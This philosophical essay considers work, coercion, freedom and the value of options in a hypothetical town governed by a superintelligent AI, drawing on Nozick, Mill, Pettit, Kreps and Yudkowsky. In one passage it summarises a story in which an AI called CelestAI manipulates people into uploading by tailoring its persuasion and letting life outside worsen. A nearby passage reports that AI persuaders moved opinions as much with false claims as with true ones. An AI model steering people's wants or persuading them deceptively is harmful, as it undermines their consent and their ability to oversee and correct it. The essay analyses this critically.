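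The better a tool is, the less it leaves for people to do. If Mara tells a machine to cure a patient and it does the rest, she has chosen the goal but done no more than the user of Metz's result machine. A tool that shows her a scan and leaves the diagnosis to her gives her more to do, and more chances to make a mistake. One drawback of tools is that they wait until somebody asks, whereas an agent could watch a thousand patients overnight and act as soon as one got worse.

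### Whether real stakes need real victims

Suppose the town decides that people should practise medicine without superior machines, and thirty patients a year die whom the machines would have saved. After a century, three thousand people will have died so that doctors could do work that mattered. That would be hard to justify to the patients' families. An adult who understands the risk might choose a human doctor anyway, but Ines couldn't make that choice if she got meningitis at six.

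The town could instead keep a machine in reserve, to step in only when a doctor was about to make a fatal mistake. Then nobody would die, and the doctor would still cause most recoveries. But the better the machine is at catching her mistakes, the less her patients depend on her skill. For their lives to be at stake, there must be some chance that they will die because she fails.

This is less of a problem if the only person whose life is at risk has accepted the danger. Alexander likes Bostrom's suggestion, made almost in passing, of zones where utopia is suspended. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would get no help from machines. Alexander wonders what should happen if she changed her mind as she lay dying, and whether the law should allow zones without even a safe word.

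Over a very long life, small risks add up. If each climb in the zone carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and Mara climbs once a week, she will complete 10,000 climbs in about 192 years, and her chance of surviving them all is roughly 37%. If 10,000 people do the same, about fifty of them will die in the first year. Any one climber can reasonably hope to survive the danger, but in a town full of climbers some will almost certainly die. Some of the dead will have children like Ines, who never agreed to the risk.

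Yudkowsky considers a more general argument for suffering in *Serious Stories* (2009). The argument is that a world without pain or sorrow would contain no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world that wasn't worth reading about, so a good life must contain some pain. He thinks the step from stories to lives is weak, since people who are never shot at by assassins don't find their lives emptier for it. But he admits that stories in which everything goes right are painful to read, and wonders whether a life like that would be painful to live.

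Perhaps such stories lack striving. A story about a character working hard at something difficult might hold a reader's attention without anyone getting hurt. Or perhaps writers rely on pain because it is easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause terrible pain in seconds, but giving a pleasure nearly as intense takes great skill, if anyone can do it at all. In that case, the problem is how human brains work, and people might be better off fixing that than creating more tragedies.

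George Orwell thought that people could imagine happiness only as relief from something worse. He observed that Dickens's poor family can enjoy a roast goose, but the inhabitants of imagined perfect worlds never seem cheerful. Yudkowsky guesses that technology could make every goose as delightful as it would be to someone who had once starved. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard of them finding a mere lack of pleasure unbearable.

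The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering, and Yudkowsky thinks this is probably feasible. Yudkowsky describes a middle course, which he calls the path of courage. People would still break their legs and have their hearts broken, but they would be stronger, and nothing would happen to them that could destroy a mind. This appeals to him more than Pearce's world, but he suspects he may just be afraid of a larger change, and he ends the essay by saying he doesn't know.

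Relationships give people real stakes even when machines do the work, because people who are free to leave can break each other's hearts. If Mara neglects a friend for years, she may lose him, and only he can decide whether to forgive her. A machine could prevent the loss by altering his mind, but Mara wanted him to choose her company, and she would no longer have that. These stakes don't require machines to withhold help from the sick.

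In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) warns against wanting a cause for the sake of having one. Someone who takes up a cause to improve her own life is still thinking about herself, and she would do better to look for things in the world that she cares about. The largest causes today concern people in desperate trouble. If all goes well, those causes will disappear, but he thinks people will still care about their friends and the truth. He would let machines solve any problem where a quick solution matters more than having people find it. This rule fits his verdict on the alien's cure for cancer, and it seems right for medicine.

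### People who already live without paid work

Several groups of people already live without jobs, or without needing one. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, covers studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses who depend on a partner's income. The table gives some of the main findings and a reason each group differs from the people in Mara's town.

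| Group | Finding | Difference from Mara's town |
|---|---|---|
| Danish workers who lost jobs when plants closed | Risk of death 79% higher in the year of the job loss, and still 11% higher 20 years later | Other people still had jobs |
| Lottery winners in the United States and Sweden | 85% to 89% kept working | Employers still needed them |
| Retirees in the United States | Over 90% satisfied with their lives | Most had already had a career |
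| Unemployed Europeans reaching early retirement age | Depression fell by 23% | Younger people were still expected to work |
| Public employees in Arab countries | Happier than private employees | The state gave them secure, well-paid jobs |
| Mothers at home | Those who wanted a job were the worst adjusted | Their children needed care |

Retirees do far better than the unemployed, though neither group has jobs. Chan and colleagues propose that choice is a large part of the reason, since unemployment is involuntary by definition. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for example by illness or a layoff. This group reports worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. The pattern is similar for the mothers, for whom the most important factor was whether their situation matched what they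 wanted.

Choice can't fully explain how being out of work affects people. The unemployed Europeans whose life satisfaction rose at retirement age didn't choose to reach it. Their social activities and state payments hardly changed, but nobody expected them to look for work any longer. A German study found a similar rise. In Britain, unemployment also does less harm to people whose partners or neighbours are out of work too.

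Like a retiree, Mara isn't expected to work, and her neighbours don't work either. But like the unemployed, she didn't choose to be unneeded. We can't tell from the studies which of these would matter more to her, because they don't include a society in which nobody is needed.

Some lottery winners kept working even though they didn't have to. In one of the American studies, the average prize was equivalent to about $7.2 million today, and those who stayed in work had won an average of $5.2 million. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. But all of these winners had the option of a job that somebody was willing to pay for, and we don't know how many would have kept working if a machine had already done the work.

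Retirees provide better evidence that people can adapt. In one study, well-being stayed about the same during the transition to retirement for about 70% of people, declined and then recovered for about 25%, and steadily improved for about 5%. No group declined permanently, although the sample included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring. However, other studies find that retirement speeds up cognitive decline.

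Volunteering helps retirees, and the benefits appear with as little as one hour a week, so people may need only a little useful activity. But the benefits are stronger when volunteers feel appreciated, and the people they help presumably appreciate them because they needed the help. The same hour might do less for a volunteer if everyone knew that a machine could do the job better.

Chan and colleagues say that future societies may differ greatly from the industrial ones in these studies. The researchers measured satisfaction, depression, health and sense of purpose, so their results bear only on the weak claim that making a difference is good because of its effects.

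### Working and playing alongside better machines

People who use AI already hand over parts of some tasks. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) reports four online experiments in which about 3,500 people did ordinary professional tasks such as drafting emails. Some worked with an AI system first and then did a different task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. When they switched to working alone, they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored.

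This gives some support to keeping machines out of an activity, because a person may enjoy her own efforts less once she has used something better. But the experiments were short, and few people would do the tasks for fun. The bored participants had also lost a helper they might reasonably have wanted back. Mara, by contrast, climbs because she likes climbing, and she can choose not to use the machine from the start.

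Chess and Go players already live with superior machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. People kept playing, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals learned from them, making better decisions and playing new moves more often.

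Players protect their games by banning machines during a contest. They may study with a program beforehand, but using one during a game is cheating, and organisers work to catch anyone who tries. This ban is much easier to defend than a ban on medical machines because nobody dies as a result. It also shows that people can have a superior machine available and still care a great deal about doing something themselves.

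Not everyone adjusts so well, as Lee Sedol's retirement shows. Those who do may find being outclassed easy to bear partly because other people still need them for something else. A chess player who loses to her phone may go to work the next morning at a short-staffed hospital, then go home to make dinner for her children.

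## Freedom from coercion

Chess organisers can ban computers because the players have accepted the rules. If a town banned medical machines to keep its doctors useful, somebody would have to stop sick people from using them. Several ways of keeping human effort important need this kind of enforcement, so they would give people real stakes by taking away some of their freedom. How bad that would be depends on what coercion is and why it matters.

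### Threats and offers

People coerce others by force or by threats. Force is usually easy to recognise, but a threat can look like an offer, since both give a person a reason to do what somebody else wants. Nozick proposed a way to tell them apart in his essay "Coercion" (1969). According to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, Nozick thought that a person coerces someone into not doing something only if he threatens her with a consequence for doing it, the threat makes doing it a substantially worse choice, and he makes the threat in order to stop her. A threat is to make her worse off than some baseline if she refuses, whereas turning down an offer leaves her where she was.

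Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats his slave every day says one evening that he won't do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain job now. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, because the slave expects a beating anyway, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because nobody should beat him at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him.

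Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", which is roughly what would happen if the person making the proposal took no part. This works for the merchant but is a poor guide when one provider supplies everything, as in Mara's town. Suppose the AI system that feeds everyone there tells Mara it will stop feeding her unless she gives up climbing. Without the system she would have no food, so on this baseline alone it is making her an offer. On either of Nozick's baselines it is threatening to starve her, assuming she has a right to be fed.

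### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) argues that people use "coercion" to mean two things. One is a wrong that one person does to another. Garnett compares a private pharmacist, who charges a fair $50 for an urgently needed medicine, with a public pharmacist, who should provide it free but demands a $50 bribe. Both customers must pay $50 or go without. Only the public pharmacist's customer can say he was coerced and ask for his money back, because only he had a right to the medicine.

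Coercion in the other sense means being subject to someone else's will, which is a way for a person's life to go badly. Suppose a buyer offers a desperately poor man $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price. The man has no right to the buyer's money, so the buyer does not coerce him in the sense that concerns rights. But the man has no acceptable choice except to serve the buyer's purpose, and Garnett thinks this is bad for him even if he is right to accept. Conversely, suppose a customs official threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless the traveller pays a $100 bribe. The official wrongs the traveller but doesn't control him, because he could easily refuse.

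Roughly, a person is subject to another's will in this way if she thinks she has no acceptable alternative, the other person has arranged this to make her act, and he has a purpose in doing so that isn't her reason for acting. So even a kind ruler can coerce people. Suppose the AI system will close the cliff unless Mara wears a helmet, and she couldn't bear to stop climbing. The system's purpose is to protect her head, but she wears the helmet only to keep the cliff open. If she would have worn it for safety anyway, then on Garnett's account she isn't coerced.

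### A ruler that never interferes

Most of the time, the system in Mara's town doesn't even ask people to wear helmets. Whether Mara is free depends on which of three notions of freedom we use.

Isaiah Berlin called the first of them negative liberty and described it as "non-interference, which is the opposite of coercion" (quoted in Garnett, 2022, *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*). Mara is free by this standard, because nobody stops her from doing anything or threatens her.

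Self-direction, which Berlin called positive liberty, means running one's life by one's own judgement. Philosophers have explained it as, for example, acting rationally or authentically. Someone too indecisive to take any of her many options has plenty of negative liberty but doesn't direct herself. Mara seems to be self-directed, as long as the system hasn't been shaping her judgement. Berlin distrusted positive liberty because a ruler could claim to know people's true selves and force them to be "free". A machine that knew Mara better than she knew herself could make that claim more convincingly than any human ruler has.

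The philosopher Philip Pettit defends non-domination. On his view, which Garnett summarises, a person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if he never does. So if the system could lock Mara in her house and nobody could stop it, she is already unfree. Nozick's *Tale of the Slave* makes this easier to believe by describing a series of ever kinder masters. The first beats his slave on a whim. A later one lets his slaves work wherever they like for wages, as long as they send him three-sevenths of their pay and return to the plantation if he calls them in an emergency. These slaves may go for years without an order, but it is hard to call them free.

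Defenders of negative liberty, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that unused power matters only because someone may use it. If the chance of that is zero, Mara can do everything she could do without a ruler. This is a fair reply about her options, but not about her standing, since she has her freedom only because the system continues to allow it. In practice she also can't know that the chance is zero, and an error or a change in the system's goals could affect everyone at once. John Locke made a similar point about kings when he wrote that it is worse to face the arbitrary will of one man who commands a hundred thousand than that of a hundred thousand separate men.

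Pettit designed his theory for human rulers, who can be unwilling to interfere but still able to. This distinction is less clear for a machine. If its program rules out locking people in their houses, we could describe that as good will or as a lack of power. It probably matters more who can change the program. If the residents can inspect the system and correct it or switch it off, its power is no longer arbitrary and Mara is free in Pettit's sense too. But her freedom depends on the system keeping its rule against locking people in if it can rewrite itself.

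### Which reasons survive a wiser machine

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with a person only to protect others. He thought her own good was a reason to argue or plead with her, but not to compel her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coercion*).

One of his reasons is that people usually know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go. If a machine understood Mara's good better than she does, the claim about knowledge would no longer apply to her. The claim about care still would, because a ruler can know exactly what is good for someone without wanting it for her.

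Mill also thought that everyone learns from "experiments in living", because when some people try different ways of life, others can see how they turn out. A machine that could predict the results would make most experiments unnecessary. But a prediction that Leo will enjoy his warm baths for the next fifty years doesn't settle whether he is living well, and people might still learn something about that by knowing him.

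Freedom also matters because choosing is part of a good life. Mill compared judgement to a muscle that people strengthen by using it. If machines could strengthen anything, people wouldn't need to choose for themselves to improve their judgement, but Mara's choices would still have to be her own, just as nobody else can understand a proof for her. This supports the strong claim that freedom is good in itself, but it doesn't show that freedom outweighs other goods. Garnett repeats an example from Stephen Darwall about a child who doesn't want to eat her broccoli. Deciding for herself is good for her, and she loses that if she is made to eat it, but her health may matter more. If freedom were only one good among others, a ruler could weigh Mara's freedom against her other interests in the same way.

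Darwall thinks an adult's case is different because she has a right to decide what she eats, even if she decides badly. This reason holds up best because knowing more does not by itself give anyone authority. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation succeeds.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is a serious challenge to this. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one party normally has legitimate authority over a person who would do better, by her own reasons, to follow its directives than to decide for herself. A machine wiser than Mara would seem to qualify on almost every subject. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. These probably include friendships and careers but not medicine doses or bridge designs. So Mara could reasonably accept the machine's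 authority on how strong her climbing rope should be but reject it on whether to climb.

### Rules instead of adjustments

A ruler could respect all of Mara's decisions and still leave her with little control over her life. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a powerful AI system whose goal is for a man to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250 and does nothing else. He appears to have made nearly all the money himself, but if the system had predicted that he would earn nothing, it would have given him the whole million, so the result was settled before he started work.

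Now suppose the system gives him a flat $1,000,000 regardless of what he earns. He earns his $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. He has received four thousand times as much help, yet he has more control, because every dollar he earns leaves him a dollar richer. If the system had chosen its gift to make him end up with exactly $1,999,750, he would have lost that control again. How the system sets the amount therefore matters as well as the amount itself. One reader suggested a simpler test, asking how much the final result would change if the person worked more or less hard.

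Yudkowsky's solution is the world of stable rules that he recommends to authors. He took the idea from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which he had thought was foolish respect for the past until he learned that it helps make the law predictable so that people can plan. Similarly, a superintelligence could help by giving people better rules that are simple enough for them to understand and use. People could then work with these rules as they work with gravity when they build aeroplanes, without having to plead for help.

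Rules can help people a great deal. For example, a town could have a rule that a drone rescues any child who falls into the river, and parents could rely on it. The proposal allows such rules, but it excludes a machine that arranges for someone to meet a particular friend on Tuesday because it has calculated that she will be happier.

One reader objected that rules that improved life might have to be so complicated that following them would be like dealing with an alien mind. Someone replied that the test is whether people can predict the rules. People can often predict a judge, although her reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of physics. Yudkowsky concedes that today's laws do badly by this standard, because nobody can know them all.

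A harder problem is who chooses the rules. If a superintelligence could foresee everyone's life under every possible set of rules, and picked the set that produced the particular lives it was aiming for, it would be doing to the whole population what the first system did with $250. To avoid this, it would have to choose rules for their general effects, without using what it knew about individuals, or let people choose the rules themselves. Stable rules also don't prevent domination if the superintelligence can repeal them at will.

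### When people consent after steering

Garnett lists changing what people want, alongside force and threats, as a way to subject them to one's will. A ruler that is good at this never has to break a rule against coercion, because it can get everyone to agree to whatever it proposes.

"Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about such a ruler. CelestAI, an AI system based on a character in the cartoon *My Little Pony*, is designed to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this most easily by uploading their minds into a virtual version of the cartoon's world, Equestria, a process that destroys their bodies. Its rules forbid it to upload anyone or edit anyone's mind without permission, so it persuades people. It learns what moves each person, and it lets life outside get worse until Equestria looks like the better choice. In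 the end almost everyone agrees, and those who do are happy. Many of them would have been appalled to know beforehand how it would persuade them.

The people in the story consent, and by their later standards they were right to. But CelestAI helped to produce those standards, so their approval is poor evidence that it treated them well. Life outside also gets worse, which is close to ordinary coercion because it makes the offer harder to refuse. A system that uses only conversation is more difficult to judge.

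*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in June) reports four experiments on how persuasive real AI systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI system. The table shows how much further opinions moved after these conversations than after a chat about a non-political topic.

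| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, later | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

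In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

The AI systems' advantage seemed to come mostly from how fast they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

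Giving people a lot of facts looks like the kind of persuasion Mill allowed. But false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. If that is also true in Mara's town, being careful isn't enough to protect her, and she has to rely on the system's honesty. Its influence might also last because she talks to it every day, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations over a long period.

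A ruler that could predict the effect of everything it said could hardly avoid influencing people, because it would also know the effect of saying nothing. Yudkowsky's proposal suggests that the system could follow general rules about what it tells people, such as answering questions truthfully, giving both sides of a disputed matter and keeping to a human pace, instead of choosing each sentence for its effect on the listener. It should also be willing to tell people exactly how it is trying to influence them. CelestAI's methods would often fail if people knew about them, whereas a good argument still works after the speaker explains why they are making it.

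### The paternalist's objection

Suppose Leo refuses treatment for ageing because he thinks eighty years is enough. If the treatment would have given him another ten thousand happy years, he is giving up more than 99% of the life he could have had. A paternalist, who thinks it can be right to overrule people for their own good, will say that Mill's principle made sense when a foolish choice could take away a few decades of someone's life at most, but that our minds didn't evolve to compare eighty years with ten thousand. The paternalist will also question whether respecting Leo's freedom is kind if he loses almost everything as a result.

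A ruler could do a lot without forcing Leo, such as introducing him to people who are a thousand years old or offering him a treatment that he could stop at any time. Yudkowsky suggests in *31 Laws of Fun* that dangerous options should have "correspondingly difficult locks", so that anyone able to open them already understands what will happen. For an irreversible choice like Leo's, the lock might be a long wait and several conversations. A wait is still some interference, but a year's delay is a small imposition when a mistake would lose him ten thousand years.

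If Leo still refuses, the best reply to the paternalist is that the coercion would be as large as his loss, because both grow with the length of the future. Keeping him alive might mean overruling him for thousands of years about whether he should exist. The paternalist can answer that the ruler would need to force him only once, since after a few years he would be glad of it. He might be, but a ruler that could also shape what he wanted could make him glad of almost anything, so it could not treat his predicted gratitude as permission. Some people in a free world will therefore miss out on a great deal that a wise ruler could have given them, and those who put the right to decide first have to accept that loss.

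## The value of having options

If Leo tries the treatment for ageing, he can stop next year, but nobody can undo his death if he refuses it and dies at eighty. Trying it leaves him more options, and some people would consider that a reason to try it even if he expects to stop.

People who say that having options is valuable could mean either of two things. Options may be useful because people don't yet know what they will want. A man who doesn't want to live past ninety might change his mind when he gets there, and then he would be glad to be alive. Or options may be good to have even if a person never uses them and has always known which one she would take. Both are reasons to keep options open, so they are easy to confuse. But when someone is certain of what she wants, only the second gives her a reason to keep the alternatives.

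### Waiting to find out

Suppose Mara decides to let a machine alter her brain after all. The operation is permanent, and she has room for only one new sense. She can choose echolocation, which she is equally likely to love or find a nuisance. Loving it would be worth 10 to her, and finding it a nuisance would be worth 2. Or she can choose infrared vision, which she is sure would be worth 6. If she has to decide today, it doesn't matter which she picks, because echolocation is also worth 6 on average. But next year she can borrow a temporary version of echolocation and find out whether she likes it.

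| Mara's plan | If she would love echolocation | If she would find it a nuisance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose echolocation now | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Choose infrared vision now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 8 because she will take echolocation only if she turns out to love it. The option value is the average she gets by choosing after she learns whether she loves it, minus the best average she can get by choosing now, so here it is 8 − 6 = 2. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if a year without either sense loses her less than 2.

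The option value can shrink or vanish. If surgeons could reverse the operation for free, Mara could take echolocation today and switch if she hated it, so she would gain nothing by waiting. If infrared vision were worth 11, nothing she learned about echolocation would change her decision. If she had only an even chance of learning anything from the trial, waiting would be worth 7 and the option value would be 1.

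Waiting is also useless if the only way to learn is to choose. Someone who puts off having children to keep her options open learns very little about what being a parent would be like.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, the economist David Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a menu now and will choose one item from it later. He assumed that a person never ranks a menu below a smaller menu contained in it. He also assumed, roughly, that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to any larger menu that contains the first makes no difference either. He showed that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She ranks menus as if she had listed the tastes she might come to have, worked out how good the best item on each menu would be for each taste, and added up the results.

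Mara's list has two entries. A menu with only echolocation scores 10 + 2 = 12, a menu with only infrared vision scores 6 + 6 = 12, and a menu with both scores 10 + 6 = 16. She therefore prefers the menu with both, although she will get only one. If she knew her future tastes, that menu would be worth no more to her than its best item.

### Options that nobody uses

We need a case without uncertainty to test whether unused options are good in themselves. *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino, 2014) describes two communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow under a dictatorship and agrees with the Party about everything. Rose lives in New York, where she could join any party she liked, and spends her free time campaigning for communism. Neither feels coerced, and both live exactly as they want. Many people nevertheless think Rose's life is better.

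Pellegrino uses the case to set out an argument for a view that Ian Carter defended in *The independent value of freedom*, an article first published in 1995:

1. Rose's life is better than Vasilij's.
2. They both do the same valuable thing, and the options that Rose doesn't take are worth nothing in themselves.
3. If one life is better than another, some other difference between them must explain why.
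4. The relevant difference is that Rose has more options.
5. So having options can make a life better in a way that doesn't depend on how good the options are.

Carter calls this the non-specific value of freedom. Being free to practise a religion has specific value if practising a religion is worth doing, whereas non-specific value is the value of freedom simply as freedom. Freedom can have this value without being good in itself. People want money before they know what they will buy, and they can want freedom in the same way. The reason is again uncertainty, here about which freedoms will turn out to be useful. So only part of what Carter defends is the strong claim that the unused options would be good for Rose even if she could never have wanted them.

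The example isn't a very clean test of that claim. Vasilij lives under a government that would punish him if he changed his mind, so readers may be objecting to domination rather than to his lack of options. Suppose he lived instead on a remote island where everyone happened to be a communist and nobody would stop him from founding another party, though he had never heard of one. It is much less obvious that Rose's life would be better than his.

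Pellegrino rejects Carter's view and describes three more people. Ludwig's family put him in front of a piano before he could understand what it was, and he has had a rich life as a pianist without ever choosing it. Franz, the son of poor peasants, chose to take up the violin late and became an acclaimed performer. Wolfgang moved freely from one failed venture to another and now does nothing. It seems natural to rank Franz's life first, Ludwig's second and Wolfgang's last. If only freedom counted, Wolfgang's life would be as good as Franz's and better than Ludwig's.

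Carter can reject that ranking by saying that freedom is one good among several and that Ludwig's music outweighs Wolfgang's freedom. Pellegrino has a better objection, which he calls the liberal repugnant conclusion. Suppose that one excellent option is worth 10 and that every option, good or useless, adds 0.1 for the freedom it gives. A menu with only the excellent option is worth 10.1, while a menu of 102 useless options is worth 10.2. Enough useless options will outweigh any single option, however good. Carter's defenders could avoid this by saying that each extra option adds less freedom value than the one before. If the first adds 0.1 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, any number of useless options adds less than 0.2 in total.

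Pellegrino prefers to say that freedom has no value of its own but enables other things to have value. Franz's music is worth more as part of his life because he chose it. This is also plausible for friendship. Mara wanted her friend to be able to stay away, because his company would mean less to her if he couldn't. On this view, an unused option can matter a great deal when it lets something good count as chosen, but adding a thousand useless options to Mara's life would not benefit her.

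### Counting options

Anyone who thinks that more freedom is better needs some way to tell which of two people has more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing menus:

- **No choice:** any two menus with only one item offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- **More is better:** a menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
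- **Independence:** adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Each axiom seems reasonable, but together they allow only one ranking, in which menus with more items offer more freedom and menus with equally many items tie. Suppose Mara can travel only by train and Leo only by blue car. By the no-choice axiom, they are equally free. If each also gets a red car, they are still equally free by independence, so a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one.

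Pattanaik and Xu considered this absurd and called the counting rule naive. They concluded that at least one axiom had to be dropped, and they suspected the independence axiom because it ignores how similar the options are. Gaining the option of a red car adds much more freedom for someone who could only take a train than for someone who already had a blue car. Amartya Sen thought the deeper problem was ignoring what people want. If only the number of options counted, a choice among three ways to be executed would offer as much freedom as a choice among three good careers.

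Replacing counting with a measure of variety is surprisingly hard. Van Hees (2004) reviews several attempts in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. One proposal measures the distance between the two most different items on a menu. By that measure, people who may express only far-left and far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. That solves the problem of the two cars, but it implies that a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

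Van Hees then tried to repair the independence axiom. In his version, if two menus rank equally and the same item is added to both, the menu that differs more from the new item should rank higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it should still do so when the new item differs from it at least as much as from the other menu. The obvious way to measure how much an item differs from a menu is to compare it with the most similar item on the menu. With this measure, holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks are enough to produce a contradiction.

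A menu offering only the one-week holiday ties with a menu offering only the four-week holiday. If the three-week holiday is added to both, {1, 3} beats {3, 4}, because the new holiday is two weeks away from the one-week holiday but only one week away from the four-week holiday. If the two-week holiday is then added, it is one week away from the nearest item on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. Adding the holidays in the other order reverses the ranking. Adding the two-week holiday first makes {2, 4} beat {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}. Each menu therefore offers more freedom than the other, which is impossible. Measuring from the least similar item also leads to a contradiction.

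Variety may still matter, even though these results show that nobody should expect a simple formula for it. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* explains why variety seems to matter more than the number of options. Someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel might be wrong, and a train would be better insurance against that mistake than a red car. Similarly, a state that allows only heterosexual marriage doesn't give its citizens much more choice by letting them pick from many fonts for the marriage certificate. Garnett also compares a fridge of fifty identical cans of Coke with one of five hundred, and hardly anyone would care which she could choose from. He still thinks the number of options should be one part of the measure. But if variety matters more, Mara's town could offer ten thousand flavours of ice cream and still offer very little choice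 about how to live.

Garnett's insurance argument relies on uncertainty, and it is hard to find evidence for the strong claim that doesn't rely on it too. Even a person who ranks menus purely by counting their options meets Kreps's conditions. She makes the same choices as someone who expects to want just one of the options and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Each possible taste is satisfied by a single option, so the number of tastes a menu can satisfy equals the number of items on it. So nobody could tell from her choices alone whether she values options for themselves or is merely unsure what she will want.

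### How an offer can do harm

Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse. But an added option can sometimes make a person worse off just by being available, even though she is free not to choose it.

In "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave some reasons why having more options can be worse. Once a person can choose, other people can hold her responsible for what she chooses, and they may pressure her to choose as they would. Before doctors could test for genetic disorders during pregnancy, nobody could blame parents for having a child with one. Now parents who decline a test may have to explain themselves. Mara's daughter, Ines, could learn Portuguese overnight if Mara agreed to a brain edit. If most of the other children in town have had the edit, Mara will have to defend her refusal every time Ines can't follow the conversation.

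J. David Velleman's "Against the Right to Die" (1992) argues that being offered an option can leave someone worse off even if she turns it down and is right to do so. A person invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but she can no longer be absent by default, as she is on other evenings. Velleman thinks that offering a patient euthanasia has a similar effect. Before the offer, she was alive by default and didn't owe anyone a reason. After it, she is alive because she has decided to be, and her family may wonder why, particularly if her care is expensive. This would matter in a world where people could live for thousands of years and end their lives painlessly at any time.

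Velleman has identified a real drawback, but it doesn't settle whether people should have the option. Married people who can divorce also have to think about why they stay, and most would still rather have that choice. The drawback has to be weighed against how badly some people need the option.

Yudkowsky discusses more everyday harms in *Harmful Options* (2008). An ideally rational agent would never be worse off for having another option, but a limited one must spend effort evaluating it. He points out that anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were always the winning one. Extra options can also make people less satisfied with what they choose. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen others, and people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. A luxury car looks less impressive to its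 owner once she has seen one rival that is faster, another that is cheaper and a third that uses less fuel.

He also recalls an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests. In 2016, however, 23 laboratories jointly tested the idea behind this experiment, that self-control uses up a limited store of mental energy, and found almost no effect.

Yudkowsky describes a video game with an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy to the prize. A player who never takes the corridor may still enjoy the game less, because she knows that every fight was unnecessary. One of his readers said that *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* has this flaw, since players can get around nearly every obstacle through the ventilation system. Yudkowsky also imagines a Devil who ruins someone's life purely by making offers that the victim never accepts.

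A person can sometimes protect herself by getting rid of an option. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu because it commits them. If the thought of calling for a lift spoils Mara's climb, she could tell the machine beforehand not to answer unless she is injured. This helps with temptation but not with the pressure that Dworkin described. If Mara gave up the right to have Ines's brain edited, the neighbours could blame her for that too. One reader of *Harmful Options* observed that some people would like a prenuptial agreement but don't want to be the one to suggest it, and would prefer the law to require one.

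### Offers that must be refused every day

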